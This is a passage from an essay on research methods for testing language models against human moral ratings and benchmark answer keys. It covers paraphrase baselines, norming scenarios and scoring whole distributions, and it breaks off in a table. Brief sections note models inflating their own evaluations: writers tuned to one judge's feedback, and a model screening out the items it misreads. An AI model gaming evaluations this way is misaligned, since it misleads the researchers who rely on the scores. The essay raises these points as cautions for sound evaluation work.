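Matching people on a clear scenario isn't conclusive either. In Wu and Dreher's whistleblowing study, all five models matched people's moral ranking, but they rated a person's desire to help others 0.65 to 3.52 points higher on a six-point scale when that person reported the fraud, while people's ratings barely changed (−0.01).

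When people understand a scenario but disagree about it, a model that misses the average may still be close to one group's view. For example, GPT-4o-mini's rating of 3.81 for the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners may be close to the view of people who strongly approved. But its ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 2.93 among people, so it didn't reproduce the disagreement.

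Misses are hardest to interpret when people are confused. GPT-4o-mini gave the rescued tree a 3.61, and at least four explanations would fit:

- The model responded to the familiar words and missed the edit, which would be a failure to understand the sentence.
- It treated the sentence as a slip, despite the instructions, and rated the ordinary kitten rescue, as some participants may have done.
- It took the sentence literally and rated saving a tree as a good deed, while confused participants pulled people's average towards zero. In that case, the model read the sentence better than they did.
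- It could have predicted that people would answer near the middle, but the prompt asked it to rate the act, not to predict people's ratings.

### Which claim does a miss count against?

A miss is evidence against a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that understands moral situations misses people's average on 5% of clear scenarios, and that a model without this understanding misses it on 50%. Someone who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, and then sees one miss on a clear scenario, should put the chance that the model understands at

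$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.50} \approx 9\%$$

When a scenario is confusing, people's average rating may reflect guesses, their own corrections to the scenario, and clicks on the midpoint, so even a model that understands will often fail to match it. Suppose a model that understands misses the average 60% of the time, and one that doesn't misses it 80% of the time. If the two kinds of model are equally likely at the start, a miss lowers the chance that the model understands only from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.80), or 43%. A miss on a confusing scenario is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a model understands moral situations.

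A miss on an unclear scenario still counts fully against the claim that a model predicts people's average rating. Such a model should rarely miss, whether the participants were thinking hard or clicking near the middle. Random error doesn't excuse a miss on the 2025 rewordings, because their average ratings are precise. Misses also count fully against the claim that CENTAUR can simulate people in any experiment that can be expressed in words. Strictly speaking, one clear miss refutes a claim about "any" experiment, but it's more useful to know how often a model misses and on what.

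Researchers have had a similar argument about theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out that most of the evidence for this ability in language models consists of answers that match people's. Most of the evidence against it comes from altered test items, which critics use to argue that models don't reach their answers the way people do. Both sides can be right because they are testing different claims. Hu and colleagues also warn that deliberately tricky items may test general reasoning instead of theory of mind.

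*Not Even Wrong* argues that CENTAUR is on the way to becoming a model of behaviour without cognition. If so, failing to predict people's answers to baffling sentences counts against CENTAUR more than it would against most models, because those answers are behaviour too.

A moral rating can't show whether a model or a person detected something odd in a scenario, because the scale has no option for expressing doubt. This weakens the objection that a model that understood the sentence about the tree would have detected the oddness and surely wouldn't have rated the act almost as highly as rescuing a kitten. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5, when asked, is good at estimating how confusing people will find a scenario, so a moral rating alone can leave out information that the model has.

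Some researchers need a model that responds to confusing questions as people do, because they use it to try out draft questions before paying participants, and some drafts will be confusing. If every simulated participant confidently gave the rescued tree a 3.6, the researcher would keep a sentence that a pilot study with real people might have exposed. This use is a reply to defenders of the models who object that nobody needs a simulation of people reading nonsense, and that it's perverse to mark a model down for failing to copy a measurement error. Developers who don't want confusing items to count can restrict their claim to clear ones.

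### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Even when a scenario is clear, a model that changes its answer after an edit may not be responding to the new meaning, because models sometimes change their answers after any edit at all. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. For comparison, they paraphrased one sentence in each question instead. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the gender swap and 14.1% of the time after the paraphrase, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% could be mistaken for gender bias. A larger model changed its answer 7.4% of the time after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but significant difference.

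One method compares each edit with a paraphrase of similar size. Researchers calculate what share of a text's tokens the edit changed, then have another model paraphrase the original while changing about the same share. The sizes need to match because bigger paraphrases have bigger effects. When asked whether patients could look after themselves at home, a small Llama model changed its answer in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%.

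Yang and colleagues compare probabilities as well as answers. If the chance of a "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model's most likely answer is still yes, but the model has reacted. They measure how far the probabilities move after the edit and after its paraphrase, and test whether the edit moves them further on average.

They used this method to recheck MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found that the patient's gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Only five of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrase, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller of two Llama models.

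The method can detect real effects, though. When the researchers swapped a patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed 87% of its answers. In a set of professional biographies, making the person female lowered two models' odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%, though very few of their final answers changed. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model ignores gender, especially in the MedPerturb tests, which used only 100 texts. If some paraphrases slightly change the meaning, the baseline will be too high, which makes real effects harder to detect.

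Rewording a scenario can change a model's verdict even when the events stay the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, edited 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small, irrelevant edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts from four models, which is within the range for repeated runs on unchanged text (4–13%). Retelling the dilemma from a different point of view changed 24.3%. So rewriting "You see a man lashing his pony" as a sentence about Person X may not be a neutral edit.

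Yang and colleagues worried about models that react to something they should ignore. Schröder and colleagues complain instead that models reacted too little, but a baseline of matched paraphrases would help there too. CENTAUR's average shift of 1.25 points looks more human than GPT-4o-mini's 0.42, but without that baseline we can't tell how much of the 1.25 was a response to meaning and how much would have followed any edit.

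### Four versions of one scenario

A researcher can separate a failing model from an unclear scenario by writing three edited versions of each original scenario, all with the same number of changed words. For example, each edit might replace two words in a nine-word scenario.

| Version | Sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Person X rescued an injured kitten from a tree | Agreement on a familiar scenario |
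| Paraphrase | Person X saved an injured kitty from a tree | Whether the rating stays put when the meaning does |
| Coherent rewording | Person X chased an injured kitten up a tree | Whether the rating follows a clear change of meaning |
| Incoherent rewording | Person X postponed an injured kitten into a tree | What happens when nobody can tell what Person X did |

Each participant rates only one version. The next table gives invented average ratings for people and three imaginary models, with the change from the original in brackets.

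| Rater | Original | Paraphrase | Coherent rewording | Incoherent rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 2.9 (−0.1) | −2.4 (−5.4) | −0.3 (−3.3) |
| Sticky | 3.5 | 3.5 (0.0) | 3.1 (−0.4) | 3.4 (−0.1) |
| Steady | 3.3 | 3.2 (−0.1) | −2.8 (−6.1) | 2.7 (−0.6) |
| Jumpy | 3.1 | 0.4 (−2.7) | −2.0 (−5.1) | −0.2 (−3.3) |

If a study used only the original and the incoherent rewording, Jumpy would look excellent, with an error of 0.1 on the rewording, and both Sticky (3.7) and Steady (3.0) would fail. The other versions show that this is unfair to Steady, which follows the coherent change closely and goes wrong only where the sentence makes no sense. Sticky rates chasing an injured kitten as a very good deed, and unclear wording can't explain that rating. Jumpy's answer to the incoherent sentence is weak evidence in its favor, because a harmless paraphrase lowers its rating almost as much.

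Subtracting the change after the paraphrase from the change after the coherent rewording allows for a model's reaction to any edit. The results are −5.3 for people, −6.0 for Steady, −2.4 for Jumpy and −0.4 for Sticky. The subtraction is crude for a single scenario, since another paraphrase might have affected Jumpy differently. A real study would need dozens of scenarios, with several paraphrases of each.

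If the pattern held across that many scenarios, Steady's results would support the claim that it understands moral situations and count against the claim that it simulates people in any experiment. Sticky's results would count against both claims.

The choice of coherent rewordings also matters. Chasing an injured kitten is obviously cruel, so a model that tends to give extreme ratings would do well on it. Some coherent rewordings should be ones that people rate near the middle of the scale, as they did most of the 2025 rewordings. "Person X photographed an injured kitten in a tree" replaces the same two words and might average about −0.3. If Steady rated that sentence accurately but still missed the incoherent one, its error would be due to the incoherence rather than a difficulty with mild ratings. Other rewordings should describe unusual but possible acts, like looking for the key to someone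 else's briefcase, because a model might rate only familiar acts accurately.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a test close to the coherent half of this design. They gave 22 models moral dilemmas along with versions that added context, for example by turning anonymous hostages into "your family". They also varied the form of the question and the order of the options, and combined 60 answers from each model for each version. For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the scenarios, and each person saw one version of each.

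Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't reliably shift their answers as people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, compared with 35% for OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model. But the small model's shifts followed people's more closely for two of the three kinds of context, with rank correlations of .52 and .61 against GPT-4o-mini's .40 and .50. With only 20 scenarios, differences of that size could easily be chance, but they are still a reason to measure shifts directly instead of inferring them from agreement on the originals.

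### When to score the whole distribution

The average is good enough when people mostly agree, or when a researcher only wants to know which acts people judge more harshly. It isn't enough when people disagree, or when a researcher wants a model to replace a whole sample, because the spread of the answers affects every significance test. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that models reproduced reasonably well how survey preferences differed between conditions, but missed the variability and the extremes in the quantities people said they would buy.

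A measure of fit for ratings should account for the order of the scale, which total variation distance ignores. If everyone answers 3, a model that predicts 4 for everyone and one that predicts −4 both get the worst possible score, 1. Earth mover's distance measures how far, in scale points, the predicted answers would have to move on average to produce the real distribution. It is 1 for the first model and 7 for the second. If half of people answer −3 and half answer 3, a model that predicts 0 for everyone predicts the mean correctly but has an earth mover's distance of 3.

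Asking a model the same question hundreds of times is a poor way to get a distribution of answers, because the model mostly repeats one answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to name one destination produced only two different destinations, while a single request for a whole distribution produced 35.

Dillion and colleagues asked models to describe people's answers directly. In one prompt, they asked what share of people would choose each rating. With another method, they asked for a mean and standard deviation, which they turned into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. The table shows the average earth mover's distance on their 144 scenarios, where lower is better.

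| Model | Same question 500 times | Stated shares | Stated mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.16 | 1.92 | 1.02 |

Asking for a mean and standard deviation worked better than repeated questions for all four models. Stated shares worked best for GPT-5 but worse than repeated questions for GPT-3.5 and Qwen, and Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 scenarios. On the 73 scenarios where every method worked for Qwen, however, the mean and standard deviation did slightly worse than repeated questions (1.14 compared with 1.10). Researchers therefore have to check which method suits the model.

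The method also has to suit the scenario. A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent two opposing camps, however well the model estimates the mean and standard deviation. For a contested item like the rightfully convicted prisoners, it's better to have the model state the share of people who would give each answer, if it can do so reliably.

Asking for shares also changes the claim under test. A model that states the right shares can forecast a sample's answers, but it hasn't simulated any one participant. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as economic games and personality questionnaires, and found that models good at predicting individuals weren't always good at matching the distribution of responses. General-purpose models predicted the average more accurately but underestimated how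 much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data reproduced more of that variation but often did worse at predicting what a particular person would do.

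## How can a researcher decide whether a scenario is meaningful enough?

A test that compares coherent rewordings with incoherent ones only works if someone can tell the two apart. The writer of a sentence is a poor judge of its coherence, because the writer already knows what it is supposed to mean. Psychologists and linguists usually have a separate group of people rate the material before the main study, a practice called norming.

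Neither side of the dispute over moral scenarios did quite this. Schröder and colleagues do not describe a trial run of their 30 rewordings. Dillion and colleagues asked people how confusing each scenario was, but the same people also gave the moral ratings.

The procedure below combines established norming practice with two checks (retelling and an extra answer option) that address the ways people respond to nonsense.

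| Step | What it catches that the other steps miss |
|---|---|
| 1. State the judgement to be measured | A clear sentence that makes people judge the wrong thing |
| 2. Try to picture the scenario | Missing or impossible details, before anyone has spent money on raters |
| 3. Have separate raters score clarity and plausibility | Sentences that readers know they can't follow or don't believe |
| 4. Ask other readers to retell the scenario | Readers who misunderstand without noticing |
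| 5. Offer a "does not make sense" answer in the main study | Participants who would otherwise invent a rating or click the midpoint |
| 6. Inspect the spread and shape of the answers | Disagreement among people who understood |
| 7. Fix the exclusion rules before seeing any model output | Researchers who pick the items that suit their conclusion |

### Stating the judgement and picturing the act

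People can understand a sentence perfectly and still judge something other than what the researcher intended, and no clarity rating would reveal this. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, the researchers altered questionnaire items to refer to particular political groups. They later conceded that some items may have seemed odd, and that the ones about loyalty may have measured how much people liked the group instead of how much they valued loyalty.

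For their next study, the researchers switched to the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short descriptions of acts that each violate one moral principle. The vignettes control for sentence structure, complexity and references to social groups. The scenario about lashing a pony with a whip comes from that set, but the version with a blade of grass does not. Participants may judge different things in the grass version. Someone who rates it −3 may be judging the man's intentions, and someone who rates it 0 may be judging the harm to the pony. A researcher has to decide in advance whether both answers count as the judgement under study.

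A researcher can easily check a scenario by picturing it and writing down who did what, to whom, and what changed afterwards. For the tree and the injured kitten, the researcher would have no change to write down.

Sociologists face the same problem on a larger scale in factorial surveys, where people rate descriptions whose details the researcher varies in combination. Combining jobs with education levels, for instance, will produce some descriptions of people who hardly exist, such as a surgeon without a degree. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009), in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, found that implausible cases made respondents take fewer of the details into account. Their judgements remained just as consistent, so a check of consistency alone would have missed the effect.

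The obvious remedy is to delete the impossible combinations, but this makes it harder to tell which detail affected the ratings. For example, two jobs (surgeon and cleaner) and two education levels (degree and no degree) give four descriptions in which job and education are uncorrelated. Without the surgeon who has no degree, the correlation between job and education in the remaining three is .5.

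Moral scenarios involve a similar trade-off. Schröder and colleagues wanted sentences that describe an unfamiliar act in familiar words. If a researcher deletes every strange act, familiar wording again comes with familiar verdicts, and the researcher can't tell from the test which of them a model is following.

### Clarity and plausibility need separate ratings

A single question about whether a scenario is "odd" would not distinguish the sentence about the elderly mosquito, which is clear but implausible, from the one about the runner on the marathon course, which is plausible but unclear. When McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) normed videos of immoral behaviour in *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, they had 322 Americans and 253 Australians rate the clips for clarity and, separately, for how weird or uncommon the acts were. The final set contains 69 videos.

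Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, routinely collect ratings of how plausible their test sentences are. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, explain why with an experiment on reading times. Researchers wanted to know whether people read "The photographer that the manager sent was helpful" more slowly than the same sentence with "contract" in place of "photographer". Readers might mix up the photographer and the manager because both are people. But if sending a photographer also seemed less likely than sending a contract, that could slow readers down too.

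Raters therefore score each sentence for plausibility, typically from 1 to 7. In the four collections of sentences that Amouyal and colleagues examined, each sentence had between 10 and 40 ratings on average. Researchers use the ratings in three ways:

- They drop sentences below a minimum average, such as 5, when they need plausible ones.
- They drop sentences above a maximum, such as 3, when they need implausible ones. ("The clerk was granted the finger" is from one of the collections.)
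- They drop pairs whose two sentences differ too much in plausibility.

Studies of reworded scenarios could use the third method. If each rewording were as plausible as its original, a difference in plausibility couldn't explain a model's larger error on the rewordings.

Twenty raters are enough for most sentences but not for borderline ones. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of an average from 20 people is 1.5/√20, or 0.34. A sentence with a true average of 5.2 would then get an average rating below a cut-off of 5 more than a quarter of the time.

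The raters should be different people from the main participants, because someone asked to rate how confusing "shave him" is may reread the sentence and notice an edit that an ordinary participant might miss.

Researchers can avoid some of this work by taking scenarios from a set that others have already normed. *Behavioral norms for condensed moral vignettes* (2010) recommends standardised ratings of this kind over the results of pilot studies. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used one such set, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, along with some additions of their own, to study 14 language models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. But a published set may be in a model's training data, so a researcher who wants scenarios that no model has seen has to write new ones and collect ratings for them.

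### Asking readers what happened

Clarity ratings miss anyone who reads "shave" as "shame" without noticing. To catch these misreadings, a researcher can ask a few dozen readers to retell in their own words what Person X did. Two coders who haven't seen any model output can then sort the answers into literal readings, repairs, other readings and "don't know".

"Person X helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection" is a good scenario to ask people to retell. People rated it fairly ethical on average (1.76), with a standard deviation of 2.67. Perhaps some pictured X helping the man cross the road and others pictured X pushing him into traffic. A handful of retellings would settle whether they did.

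With more retellings, a researcher can expect to find rarer misreadings. If 20% of readers misunderstand a sentence, the chance that none of 20 retellers does so is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If only 10% misunderstand it, the chance is 12% with 20 retellers and 4% with 30. People who have to write a summary probably read more carefully than people who only click a number, so the rate of misreading in the retellings is likely to be an underestimate.

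The "does not make sense" answer belongs in the main study, where it gives confused participants an alternative to 0. Far fewer people gave opinions on an imaginary law when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion, so an option like this should reduce invented answers. People who understand the scenario but find the moral question hard may also choose it, and losing their ratings would make opinion look more settled than it is. A second option, "I understand it but can't decide", would separate these people from the confused participants.

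The spread of the ratings is easy to interpret only after these checks. If readers retell a sentence correctly, a wide spread is good evidence that they disagree morally. A narrow spread alone doesn't show that readers understood the sentence, because people who all misread it in the same way will also agree with each other.

### Checking 1,280 items before testing a model

In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) followed the main steps in the right order to test whether models can reason about emotions. In one story, Amy applies to two colleges, and the reader learns which one she wants to attend, how much control she thinks she has over the decision, and which one accepts her. Some questions ask how she feels, while others give her feeling and ask for one of the other facts. A language model generated 20 background stories by filling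 in a template, and each story produced 64 questions.

Before scoring any models, the researchers collected answers from 567 people, about 20 per question. They then measured how often a person's answer matched the majority of the others. When asked which outcome had occurred, people matched the majority 92% of the time in one set of text-only stories and 76% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. For emotions, the figures were 64% and 69%, compared with 25% for guessing.

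Each story had an intended emotion based on psychological theory, but in the second set these labels agreed with participants only 41% of the time. Because of this check, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the labels with the participants' majority answers. If they had kept the original labels, they would have penalised models for answering as people do.

Their check was still weaker than the full procedure. Agreement above chance shows that people weren't answering at random, but if a third of them disagree with the majority about an emotion, it doesn't show whether that third misunderstood the story or saw Amy differently. The researchers also used the same answers to validate the questions and to score the models, so an unclear question could have passed the check and left the models to be scored against a doubtful answer.

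### Six rewordings

The next table applies the procedure to six of the rewordings from Schröder and colleagues. The third column is guesswork, because nobody has yet collected retellings of these sentences.

| Rewording | People's mean (standard deviation) | What the steps would probably find | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets traps to kill rats | 1.24 (2.07) | Clear and plausible | Keep |
| Lays off a squad of surrendering enemy troops | 0.04 (2.07) | Some readers retell it as dismissing the troops, others as ceasing to attack them | Rewrite |
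| Helps a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection | 1.76 (2.67) | Some readers retell it as helping him across, others as endangering him | Rewrite |
| Closes the elevator on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 (2.22) | Clear but implausible | Keep, but report separately from realistic acts |
| Rescues a tree from an injured kitten | 0.80 (2.14) | Nobody can say what the danger was without inventing it | Exclude from a test of moral understanding |
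| Campaigns to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 (2.93) | Clear and plausible, but easy to misread | Depends on the retellings |

The sentences about the rats and the troops have the same standard deviation, but only one needs rewriting. A researcher who screened by standard deviation alone would treat them alike and would discard the sentence about the prisoners first.

The scenario about prisoners is the hardest to decide. It is coherent, and people do campaign for the release of guilty prisoners, for example because they think the prison terms are too long. So it looks like a contested item that belongs in the test.

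But a modest amount of misreading could account for all of the extra spread. If a fifth of participants read "rightfully" as "wrongfully", they might have rated the sentence like the original, which had an average of 2.60 and a standard deviation of 2.19. To produce the published figures, the other four fifths would then need an average of −2.34 and a standard deviation of 2.16, which means they would disagree with each other no more than people did about the original.

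If nearly everyone retells the sentence correctly, the researcher should keep it and score models against the whole distribution of people's answers. If many people don't, a clearer wording would be "prisoners who committed the crimes they were convicted of", which is longer but harder to misread. The researcher should not exclude the sentence just because people disagree about it, since a model of moral judgement ought to handle moral disagreement.

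### Where to draw the line

None of these checks seems to have an agreed threshold. The plausibility cut-offs of 5 and 3 are conventions of particular studies, and Amouyal and colleagues leave the researcher to decide how much noise is acceptable.

The choice of cut-off greatly affects how many of the 30 disputed rewordings a researcher would exclude. If participants rated confusion from 1 to 7, as the models did, and the sentences' average ratings roughly follow a bell curve, excluding those that average above 4 would remove about three. A cut-off of 3 would remove about 12, and a cut-off of 2 about 22.

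Excluding sentences after seeing the results can make a model appear to succeed or fail. The next table uses the averages that Schröder and colleagues published to show how GPT-4o-mini would score on the 30 rewordings under different exclusion rules.

| Rule | Sentences left | Average error | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 30 | 2.78 | .53 |
| Drop sentences with a standard deviation above 2.5 | 24 | 2.62 | .64 |
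| Drop sentences with a standard deviation above 2 | 7 | 1.73 | .95 |
| Keep only edits that moved people's average across zero | 8 | 4.24 | −.79 |

A defender of the model could argue for the third rule by saying that people's answers should be reasonably stable. A critic could argue for the fourth by saying that an edit that doesn't change whether an act is good or bad is a weak test of understanding. Both arguments sound sensible, but the same ratings show a near-perfect correlation or a strongly negative one depending on which rule the researcher chooses.

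Neither result means much. The seven sentences that pass the third rule include the one-second detour, the coat on a warm day and the false rumour about being a teacher. People's average ratings for all seven stayed on the same side of zero as for the originals. A model that matched people perfectly on the originals and ignored every edit would also score .95 on these sentences, so they can't show whether a model ignores the edits. The fourth rule is unfair to GPT-4o-mini. The model's ratings never crossed zero, so this rule selects only the sentences where it ended up on the wrong side.

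Fixing the rules in advance prevents this kind of selection, if readers can verify that this was done. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. Under this standard, a report should state what results would falsify its conclusions, whether the developers registered those conditions beforehand, and how the human baseline differed from the test given to the model. The same criteria suit studies that use moral scenarios.

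A registered rule might exclude any scenario that more than 10% of readers retell wrongly or more than 10% of participants call senseless. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but a researcher who sets them in advance can't adjust them later to get the result they hope for. Publishing the results for the excluded scenarios and for a few other cut-offs also lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off chosen.

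### Can a model do the screening?

Norming takes time and money, and researchers often go through several drafts. Amouyal and colleagues tested whether language models could replace people in rating how plausible sentences are. They asked each model for 20 ratings per sentence and compared the averages with people's. When GPT-4 was given examples suited to each collection of sentences, its ratings correlated with people's at .78 to .92. Two random halves of the human ratings correlated at .87 to .94, which is a rough upper limit for the model. A set of GPT-4 ratings for one sentence cost about two cents.

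GPT-4 was good at sorting plausible sentences from implausible ones, but matching pairs of sentences for plausibility was much harder. The researchers tested this with GPT-3.5 because its ratings correlated best with people's on the relevant sentences (.79). For the difference in plausibility within each pair, the correlation was only .31, and no cut-off selected the same pairs as the human ratings with acceptable accuracy.

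The models' ratings also varied far less than people's, as they do for moral scenarios, so repeated ratings from a model can't replace the sixth step.

Dillion and colleagues asked three models to predict how confusing people would find the wording of each of 204 scenarios, then compared the predictions with people's own confusion ratings. The correlation rose from .31 for GPT-3.5 to .46 for GPT-4o-mini and .81 for GPT-5, which is no longer a new model.

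The .81 correlation may overstate how useful the predictions are for borderline sentences. The pool combines 174 scenarios that people mostly found clear with the 30 rewordings from Schröder and colleagues, many of which people found unclear. Judging from the published averages and test statistics, a label that only recorded whether a scenario was one of those 30 would correlate at roughly .7 with human confusion. GPT-5 did better than such a label, and GPT-4o-mini did worse. But researchers mainly need help with the doubtful sentences, and the paper doesn't report how well GPT-5 ranked the 30 rewordings among themselves.

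Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) look directly at borderline cases in *STRIVE*. They had models write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action and are meant to range from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. Eight psycholinguistics students sorted 120 such sentences into the four plausibility categories, and so did GPT-5.1.

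The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged .529 between two students and .530 between GPT-5.1 and a student, so the model agreed with a student about as well as another student did. But even the best model classified only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences correctly. The students' ratings also varied most on those sentences, which suggests the boundary itself is blurry.

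### Letting a model choose its own test

Suppose a researcher has 100 scenarios that people find clear, and a model misreads 20 of them. The researcher asks the model which scenarios people would find confusing, and it flags 15 of the 20 it misread and five of the others. If the researcher drops everything the model flagged, 80 scenarios remain and the model misreads five of them. Its error rate has fallen from 20% to about 6%, although neither the model nor the people have changed.

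It is risky to screen scenarios with the same model you plan to test, because the scenarios it rates as strange may be the ones it handles badly. These may include unusual acts that people understand easily, like looking for the key to someone else's briefcase. Dillion and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by using people's confusion ratings. But they also suggested using models to flag unclear items, and a researcher who did so could easily run into the problem, since GPT-5 was both a tested model and the best predictor of confusion.

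A model used to screen scenarios for its own test may not be very good at selecting the ones it will rate accurately. Across 144 scenarios, GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings was unrelated to the size of its errors (*r* = −.02), and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when it was further off (*r* = .20). Predicted confusion might track errors better than confidence does, but Dillion and colleagues don't report that comparison.

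*STRIVE* contains a clearer warning. Its models first wrote a set of sentences and then revised it using feedback from a judge, another model that checked the set for problems. Baghel and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-30B. The table shows the percentage of sets that received the top grade before and after revision. (The grade also depends on whether the characters would look different in pictures.)

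| Writer | Source of feedback | GPT-5.1's grades | Qwen's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Apparently GPT-5.1 | 28% → 75% | 52% → 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently GPT-5.1 | 28% → 75% | 52% → 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 7% → not tested | 42% → 73% |

Each judge graded sets much higher after they were revised with its own feedback. When Qwen graded sets revised with the other judge's feedback, its grades changed little or fell. Baghel and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's grades for sets it helped to revise are a self-evaluation, but they still conclude that both judges found a substantial benefit from revision. Judging from the table, the writers may have partly learned what a particular judge likes. However, GPT-5.1's grades have some independent support, because its plausibility judgements agreed well with the students'.

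A screener from a different developer should reduce the circularity but won't remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the models may flag the same sentences as strange. It's safer to use a model only to suggest possible problems and have human raters decide every exclusion. Those raters should also see a random sample of the scenarios the model passed. If they check 50 and find none confusing, the researcher can be about 95% confident that no more than 6% of the passed scenarios have problems the raters would have caught.

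## Does the same problem affect other AI benchmarks?

Many AI benchmarks come with an answer key, so researchers can score a model without asking people the same questions. But if the questions are about humour or social situations, the key is only somebody's view of what people would say. With factual questions, the key may be right whatever people say, but researchers still need human data to support the popular claim that models fail questions anyone could answer.

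### Answer keys that people reject

Ying and colleagues tested the answer keys of nine benchmarks. They drew 30 items at random from each and recruited 117 people, who answered by moving sliders instead of picking an option. For a two-option question, a response agreed with the key if the slider was on the correct option's side of the midpoint, according to the key. Most questions with more options had a slider for each option, and the highest-rated option counted as the person's answer. Averaged over the benchmarks, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time.

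| Benchmark | Options | Agreement with the key | Average number of responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social support | 3 | 45% | 11 |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Everyday social situations | 3 | 68% | 6 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% | 11 |
| Irony | 2 | 73% | 9 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73% | 7 |
| Dark humour | 2 | 73% | 22 |
| Beliefs and actions | 2 | 82% | 9.5 |
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% | 10 |

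Ying and colleagues describe the 45% for social support as below chance, which they put at 50%. That seems to be a mistake, because the task has three categories (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so random answers would match the key about a third of the time. People did better than chance, but a key that more than half of their responses don't match is a poor standard for human-likeness.

One social-support item is the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The answer key labels it unsupportive, but participants gave it an average rating of 69.4 (standard deviation 21.6) on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. If 11 people rated it, the 95% confidence interval is about 55 to 84, which is above the unsupportive third of the scale, ending at 33. So the small sample doesn't explain the mismatch, and a model that called the statement supportive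 would lose a point for agreeing with the participants.

The item also lacks context. It reads like a reply, but the reader doesn't know who "she" is or what the other person said. "Unsupportive" makes some sense if that person had just complained about the quotations, because the reply contradicts them, but the reply is reassuring if they were worried that they had quoted too much. Another item in the same task, "It's been five days, no answer, I'll delete Jmabel", is marked neutral in the key. It's hard to say how supportive that is without knowing what Jmabel is.

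A low agreement rate doesn't prove that a key is wrong, though. Suppose people agree with a key 70% of the time on a ten-item benchmark. Seven people in ten might agree with it on each item, so a model that scores 100% would always match the majority. Or everyone might agree with it on seven items and reject it on the other three, so the same model would get the majority wrong three times. The averages that Ying and colleagues report fit either pattern, so the evidence for wrong keys comes from individual items like the one about the art.

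A clear item can also have a low agreement rate. In one question, Jan searches the house because a robber could be there, and the reader has to say why. The options are "Be safe", "Was afraid of criminals" and "Secure", and only the second is marked correct. Most participants rated all three as highly likely. The scenario is easy to follow, but the answer key is at fault because it allows only one of several good answers.

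Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement, and they were often confident about ratings in the middle of a scale. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that such ratings express real degrees of belief rather than confusion. That's reasonable for many items, but confidence in a judgement doesn't measure how clear the item was. Participants may be very sure of an answer after misreading a sentence, or understand it perfectly and still be unsure whether it counts as supportive.

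In the irony task, people's ratings of "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" clustered at both ends of the scale. Presumably everyone understood the insult, but people disagreed about whether a sarcastic pun is ironic. If so, the ambiguity is in the question rather than the sentence. Ying and colleagues recognise that a badly worded question can spread people's answers just as an ambiguous situation can, and they advise benchmark designers to say which they mean to measure.

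### Clear questions that people get wrong

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave people short problems about everyday causes and effects. Unlike the rescued tree example, these problems have a correct answer, or at least one that is much more likely. Each of the 142 participants completed 55 problems from a pool of 433 by choosing between two words or phrases. They were right 71% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

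The table shows people's accuracy on eight of the 11 types of problem.

| Example | Correct answer | People's accuracy on this type |
|---|---|---|
| Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet or dry? | Wet | 92% |
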